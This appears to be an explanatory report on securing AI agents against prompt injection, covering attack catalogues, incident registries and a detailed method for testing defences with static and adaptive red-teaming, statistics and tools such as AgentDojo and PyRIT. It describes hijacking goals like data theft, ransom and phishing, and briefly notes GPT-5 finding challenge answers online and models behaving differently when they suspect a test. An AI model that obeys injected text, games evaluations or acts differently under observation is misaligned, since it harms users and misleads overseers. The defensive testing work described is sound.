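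Catalogues also don't measure how well a defence works. A company can mark a technique as covered because it has installed a detector, even if the detector misses most attacks that use it. Sundar's centre ran into this problem with ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer networks. One of its case studies, about the hacking group Volt Typhoon, shows how high coverage of the listed techniques can hide gaps in protection.

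### NIST's overlays, still mostly a plan

NIST is working in the opposite direction, from a general set of security measures to particular uses. Its Special Publication 800-53 lists controls, such as restricting access and keeping logs, for all kinds of information systems. An overlay selects from these controls and adapts them to one kind of system. An organisation that already uses the general list could use an overlay to protect an AI system instead of adopting a separate scheme.

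The project covers five uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI only. As of 20 October 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), listed only those two documents. The project's name had changed because an executive order had told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". A company that wants to secure an email assistant or a coding agent therefore doesn't yet have even a draft overlay to follow.

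### Which cases reach the catalogues

Any pattern drawn from published cases depends on who publishes them. Security researchers can attack a product they can buy or sign up for, but not an agent that a bank uses internally. They also look for hostile text, because that is the problem they know how to demonstrate.

Which incidents are studied can greatly change the pattern. Wang and colleagues sorted 199 incidents by cause and found that prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the real world. No attacker was involved in 62 of those 72. Someone who studied only the demonstrations would conclude that agents mainly need protection from hostile text, when the real losses give more reason to worry about agents with too much access.

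The small number of known real-world prompt injections is weak evidence that they are rare, because a theft of data can go unnoticed or unreported, whereas a missing database is hard to overlook. Still, the small number should make people hesitate before assuming that prompt injections are common.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division in a larger collection. Actual harm occurred in 5 of the 285 records that came from researchers' demonstrations or vulnerability reports, and in 179 of the 202 that came from attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker. The registry counts EchoLeak among the demonstrations.

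A few publishers can also affect the overall figures. Among 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm. One security blog was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and leaving out the ten largest sources raised the share involving real harm to 40%. That share was 54% for fully autonomous agents and 8% for assistants. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating this difference as a strong argument for keeping people involved, because the records for the two groups came from different kinds of source and nobody knows how many agents of each kind were in use.

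The registry is more useful for finding what tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for prompt injection. Those cases covered three of the registry's twelve kinds of system, and every case involved an attacker, while the registry included 92 failures that involved no attacker.

### Whether patterns and catalogues reduce attacks

Some evidence suggests that systems built on these patterns suffer fewer successful attacks in tests. CaMeL, FIDES and *SPA* all follow versions of them and stopped nearly all the standard attacks on AgentDojo. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) compared many defences for agents and also found the lowest attack success rates among those based on policies or system design. But these tests mostly used static rather than adaptive attacks.

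Wang and colleagues provide evidence closer to real incidents. When they added defences to their reconstructions, the five models caused no harm if a user had to confirm the action or if software tracked the flow of data. Checks for particular text in an action did worse, because rephrased attacks still caused some of the harm. A real user may confirm actions more carelessly than the one in the test, so the result for data tracking is probably more reliable.

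A pattern helps much less when developers implement only part of it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 500 attacks each, once as ordinary agents and once as agents that wrote a plan first. The average attack success rate fell only from 90.55% to 79.05%, and DeepSeek-V3 didn't improve. The agents could still abandon their plans after reading hostile text. The plan-then-execute pattern requires ordinary software to hold the agent to its plan, and a developer who leaves that part out loses most of the protection.

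There seems to be no comparable evidence for the catalogues. Nobody appears to have compared the number of successful attacks on companies that use ATLAS or the OWASP lists with the number on similar companies that don't. The incident collections can't provide this evidence because they don't include systems that nobody broke. Kumar and colleagues say their registry can't be used to estimate how well a defence works, and they left defences out of their statistics because too few sources described them adequately.

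## How to design a test of a defence

Incident records can't show how well a defence works, so anyone who relies on a defence has to test it. Suppose a company sells the email assistant with two defences: a detector that screens incoming mail, and a rule in ordinary code that lets the assistant send mail only to addresses its owner has approved. The company wants to know how well these defences protect an inbox from prompt injections sent by strangers.

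### What a test can prove

A test can show that a defence fails but not that it is secure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains that a system nobody has broken may have a flaw that nobody has found yet. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, which doesn't prove that the password was safe.

A single stolen message shows that the detector is not enough to protect the inbox, but showing that the inbox doesn't need the detector would take an inbox known to be secure without one, which no observation can establish. New attacks therefore give people reasons to add defences, while nothing they observe gives them a reason to remove one, so defences accumulate.

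Claiming only that the detector improves security doesn't help much, because if protected and unprotected inboxes fare equally well, the detector's supporters can reply that nobody launched the right attack, and they may be correct. Herley points out that passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks.

Herley's remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference, and to give up the claim if it makes none. The conditions have to be specific. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is no use, since one can always say that the attackers weren't motivated enough. The company could commit itself to two claims:

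- With the mail rule switched off, the detector at least halves the share of attackers who succeed.
- With the detector switched off, no hostile email makes the assistant send mail to an address its owner hasn't approved.

Either claim could turn out to be false. If the detector fails its test, the company has a reason to remove it.

### The threat model and the definition of a breach

In the company's threat model, the attacker might be a stranger who can email the owner and wants the assistant to pass on private information, delete messages or put a fraudulent link in a summary. The attacker knows how both defences work and can practise on their own account, but can't see the owner's inbox. They can send about 200 emails before somebody notices. The test doesn't cover dishonest colleagues or owners who want forbidden content, so its results won't apply to them.

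A breach is then anything on this list that the owner's request didn't call for:

- The assistant sends a message.
- It deletes, moves or changes a message.
- It contacts an outside web address, even just to load an image.
- Its summary contains the attacker's link or leaves out a message that the attacker wanted hidden.

Loading an image is on the list because data escaped that way in EchoLeak. The first item counts every unrequested message, whatever its contents, because a search for a known secret would miss the secret if it were encoded.

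Ordinary code can check nearly all of this by comparing the mailbox before and after each attempt and logging outgoing traffic. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo's checks this way because an attack that hijacks the agent might also hijack a language model judging the result. Checking whether a summary omits a message is probably the only part that needs a person or a model.

The company should write all this down before it sees any results, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that an embarrassing result wasn't a breach. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, calls this step preregistration and describes it as best practice.

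### An isolated copy with dummy data

The testers need written permission from whoever owns the system, and they should work on a copy that can't reach real people. The copy should contain invented messages and secrets, and a mail server that records outgoing mail without delivering it. The testers should also tell the model's provider about the test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful requests often got accounts suspended.

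Some mistakes in building the test environment make every defence look effective. For example, if the assistant never opens the hostile email, the attack fails whether or not the defence works. AgentDojo avoids this by listing the tool calls that each user request requires, so testers can put the hostile text where the assistant will read it.

The assistant might also be unable to do what the attacker wants. Hofer and colleagues explain that AgentDojo checks for this by giving the assistant each attacker's goal as if it were an ordinary request from the user. If the assistant can't forward a calendar when the user asks, its failure to forward one for an attacker isn't evidence that the detector works.

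### One defence at a time

The company tests four versions of the assistant.

| Detector | Mail rule | What the version is for |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Finding out how often the attacks work with no defence |
| On | Off | Measuring what the detector contributes |
| Off | On | Finding out whether the rule holds once hostile text has reached the model |
| On | On | Measuring the protection that customers get |

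The third version, with the detector switched off, is easy to forget, but it tests whether the rule works on its own. If the detector stops most attacks, the rule rarely has to stop anything, and a hole in it could go unnoticed until somebody gets past the detector.

All four versions have to be tested against the same attackers' goals, with the same number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known comparison of jailbreaks that broke this rule. One method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first got 392 responses to each request, from which software picked the most promising, while the second got one. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed. The researchers also sent plain requests, without any jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model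 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for its best jailbreak on that model. The two studies used different judges, so this comparison is also rough, but it shows how much of an attack's measured success can come from repetition.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found the same effect with agents. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports an experiment on AgentDojo with five attacker goals. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The figure was only 80% because some attacks often worked and others hardly ever did.

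The company should report results for each attack goal separately. The five goals CAISI tested ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. An average gives these goals equal weight, so a defence could improve the average by stopping only the harmless emails.

### Static attacks first, then adaptive ones

The testers start with well-known static attacks. These cost little, and if one succeeds, the company can stop the test and repair the defence before it pays for better testing. A defence that passes this stage still needs further testing, because weak defences have repeatedly looked strong against static attacks.

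The next step is to test the defence with adaptive attacks from both people and software, since each finds attacks that the other misses. CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest earlier attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

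The company should also have the same attackers target the undefended version, because a low success rate against the defended one may only mean that the attackers were unskilled.

### What to keep back until the end

CAISI's red-teamers developed their attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and measured the 81% success rate on others they had set aside. The attacks also worked in the banking, travel and messaging environments. Success on the practice tasks alone might have come from quirks of those tasks.

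The defender also has to hold back some attacks for the final measurement, because it will naturally adjust its detector to stop the attacks it has seen. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls using the same data for adjustment and for final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes in measuring what models can do. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of cases for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for adjustment and 20–30% for the final measurement. This advice applies equally well to testing defences.

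The company should split the attacks by strategy, because a random split would put rewordings of the same trick on both sides. If it has 20 strategies, it could withhold five from everyone who works on the detector.

The test should also include one use of the AI system that the defence's developers did not work with. For example, they could develop the defence using only email summaries, and the final test could include calendar invitations. Google trained Gemini against email attacks, but this did little to stop the strongest attack when it came through the calendar.

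The company can use the reserved material for only one valid test. If it changes the detector after seeing the result, those cases become part of the development data, and the company needs new ones for the next test.

### What 300 failed attacks are worth

Suppose the version with both defences survives 300 attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has probability p of success, the chance of seeing no breach is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the company can be 95% confident that p is below about 1%.

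Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the usual shortcut, the rule of three. After n cases without an event, the upper 95% confidence limit on the event's rate is roughly 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more flexible formula for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit after 300 attempts without an event is about 1.5%.

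If each email has a 1% chance of causing a breach, the attacker's 200 emails have an 87% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). To be 95% confident that 200 emails have less than a 5% chance of causing a breach, the company would need to test about 11,700 independent attempts and see no breaches.

The main difficulty is the assumption that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 300 attempts were 60 rewordings of each of five strategies. If a strategy either works on this assistant or doesn't, regardless of wording, the company has made only five independent observations. The upper limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%, so nearly half of such strategies might work.

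Wording does make some difference, so the evidence is usually better than five observations, though often much closer to five than to 300. Survey statisticians use a simple formula for groups of related observations:

effective number = total ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between rewordings of the same strategy is 0.5, then 300 attempts give about as much information as ten independent ones, so the limit is about 26%. The company can't estimate the correlation from a test with no breaches, so it should report the number of strategies as well as the number of attempts.

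Even the 45% is optimistic, because it assumes that the five strategies are a random sample of those attackers would use, when they are the ones the testers thought of.

For adaptive attacks, the company should count attackers rather than attempts, because each attempt builds on the ones before it. If 20 skilled people each get 50 attempts and none succeeds, the company has 20 observations, not 1,000. The upper limit on the chance that a similar attacker succeeds within 50 attempts is then about 14%.

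The same arithmetic shows how many attempts a test needs to detect an improvement. If attackers succeed in 20% of independent attempts without the detector and 10% with it, the company needs about 200 attempts on each version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 30 attempts on each, the company would probably miss the effect and might discard a useful detector.

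### What a long failure to break the system supports

Herley's argument still applies to these calculations, because they all depend on assumptions about the attackers. A long run of failed attacks supports only the claim that people with the same skill, knowledge and time are unlikely to break this version of the system. The strength of that support depends on how hard the attackers tried. When a trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says to check how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same checks apply to attackers. A month of failed attempts by twenty experts with the source code is better evidence than a million failed rewordings sent by a script.

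Adding a date also helps, because no test can disprove the claim that somebody will eventually breach the assistant. If the company instead claims that none of the hired attackers will breach it by the end of March, a single breach by then would disprove the claim. If they all fail, the company has learned something, though only about those attackers up to that date.

A lack of reported attacks from customers is a poor substitute for a test. Herley calculates that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, measuring whether a defence helps would probably require observing millions of users for several years. A company with a few thousand customers might never find out that its detector is useless.

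### Checking the automated scores

If a language model judges any of the results, its mistakes can easily outnumber the real breaches. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation:

measured rate = (share of successes the judge recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose 0.5% of attacks on the assistant succeed, and the judge flags 90% of the successful attacks but also wrongly flags 2% of the failed ones. The measured success rate would be 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate, and about four out of five reported breaches would be false positives.

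A judge's errors can also make one version of a system look safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. The measured failure rates are still 60% for one and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. They therefore recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each kind of attack. A detector that changes how the assistant phrases its replies could create the same false difference.

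*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared several widely used judges with 6,642 human labels of answers to jailbreaks and found that, on average, the judges did little better than chance. Attacks that make many attempts benefited most, because each attempt gives the judge another opportunity to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. The finding may overstate how bad judges are in general, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, and these probably include many difficult cases. But flagged answers are the ones counted in a reported success rate.

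In the email test, people should read every reported breach, if there are few enough, and a random sample of the attempts that the software counted as failures. If they read 300 of these supposed failures and find no breach, the true share of breaches among all the supposed failures is probably below 1%. With 10,000 supposed failures, there could still be up to 100 missed breaches, so the sample may need to be larger.

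Reading whole transcripts also reveals problems that don't show up in the scores. For example, the mail tool may have crashed before the attack could work. Models can also succeed at a task in unintended ways, as GPT-5 did when it solved some of the hacking challenges CAISI ran by finding the answers on the web. The assistant might also remark that the inbox looks like a test, and if so, it may be behaving more carefully than it would with real mail. The International Network advises testers to report such remarks alongside the results.

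### Harmless mail and false alarms

The test should also run every version on ordinary tasks with no attack present. As in AgentDyn, these should include emails with instructions the assistant ought to follow, such as a colleague's note on which file to attach. If a version completes about 80% of 100 tasks, the margin of error on its benign utility is around 8 percentage points either way. Giving all four versions the same tasks makes it easier to detect smaller differences between them.

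False alarms need a much bigger test, because hostile emails are rare. Suppose the detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, and that one document in 10,000 is hostile. Out of a million documents:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real. People will soon stop reading alarms if 99 out of 100 are false. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson used this kind of calculation to conclude that false alarms are the limiting factor in a detector's performance. He was writing about break-ins to computer networks, but the arithmetic is the same for email.

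A test set that is half attacks and half harmless documents hides this, because 99% of the alarms in it would be real. For half of the alarms to be real in the actual inbox, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in 10,000. By the rule of three, the company would need to see no false alarms in about 30,000 harmless documents to be confident of a rate that low.

### After every change of model

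The results apply only to the combination of model, tools and defences that was tested. When the company changes the model, adds a tool or connects a second agent, it has to repeat the whole test, including the adaptive attacks. Replaying the old attacks is a quick way to check for old weaknesses, but these attacks are now static and may miss new weaknesses.

The International Network warns that different providers can serve the same model with significantly different abilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. The company should therefore keep to one exact version where the provider allows it, and regularly run a small set of ordinary tasks to detect changes it might otherwise miss.

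### Tools that anyone can use

The company can first try a detector on AgentDojo, which already has a simulated inbox, calendar and file store, before building a copy of the real product. Hofer and colleagues now count more than 900 combinations of request and goal, up from 629 in the original. CAISI fixed several bugs in AgentDojo and added more serious goals: running a stranger's program, stealing data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user is due to meet.

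The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* runs and records evaluations. A tester supplies the cases, a "solver" that produces the system's response and a "scorer" that judges it. Inspect can also run an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's actions can't damage anything else, and apply rules about which tool calls to approve. CAISI's free version of AgentDojo works with Inspect.

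Microsoft's *PyRIT* is mainly for running attacks. It can run repeatable scans, carry out adaptive attacks over several turns, and test either a bare model or a complete application through the application's web interface. Its parts are interchangeable, so a tester can combine one source of requests with different disguises, targets and scorers. For prompt injection, PyRIT can put hostile text in a stored document and then query the assistant that reads it. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testing at this scale helps estimate how likely a failure is, since a model may respond differently each time.

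A tool's ready-made attacks are static when used against the company's defence, even if they were adaptive when first developed. A clean report from any of these tools therefore completes only the first stage of testing, unless testers also use the tool to develop attacks on the company's system.

### Official guidance

No government body seems to have published a finished procedure for testing a defence against adaptive attackers. CAISI's article on hijacking comes closest, but it only reports lessons from one set of experiments.

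The more formal documents cover related subjects. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, and said that guidelines for other kinds of evaluation would follow. The International Network's guide, published in July, builds on that draft and explicitly leaves out red-teaming and most questions specific to agents. Its advice on separating data, checking scores and keeping logs is still useful for red-teaming and for evaluating agents.

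NIST released a second, broader draft in August 2026. ANSI (2026), the US body that coordinates voluntary standards, describes it as a four-stage method organisations can use to build their own tests for any AI system, including agents. In January, CAISI also asked the public for information about securing agents (Federal Register, 2026), so more specific guidance may follow.

### Recording results so that others can pool them

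One company can afford perhaps 20 skilled attackers. Fifty companies could learn far more by combining their records, but only if the records are detailed enough. Chouldechova and colleagues found that it is often unclear how published studies calculated their success rates. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

The best record therefore has one row for every attempt, including failures. It needs fields similar to those used to compare incidents, plus some for information that only a test can provide.

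| Field | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| System | Exact model version, provider, settings, tools, version of the code, date |
| Defences | Detector on, with its version and threshold; mail rule off |
| Attacker | Person or software, what they knew, how many attempts they had |
| Attack | Strategy, which rewording of it, static or adaptive |
| Case | The owner's request, the attacker's goal, whether either was kept back |
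| Result | Breach or not according to the code, and according to a person; owner's task completed or not |

The exact wording of successful attacks belongs in a separate file with restricted access. Later testers need it to replay the attacks, but publishing it would help criminals until the weakness is fixed.

The strategy field matters most for pooling results. Suppose two companies each try five strategies on the same assistant and neither finds a breach. If all the strategies were different, the companies together have ten observations, and the upper limit falls from 45% to 26%. If both used the same five, the limit hardly changes, even if they add thousands of rewordings. If each report gives only "0 out of 300", readers can't tell which case applies.

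Pooled records would also be biased if companies shared only their successes. Registering each test before it starts would at least show how many results are missing.

With enough rows, analysts can separate the reasons why results vary. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show how to do this for ordinary benchmarks in a report for NIST, using statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and how much of the variation comes from different sources. The same approach could be applied to attacks to estimate how much a detector's effect changes with the attack strategy, the AI model, the use and the date. A detector might cut breaches by 90% on average and still do nothing against one strategy or on one model, and a single company's test would probably be too small to detect this.
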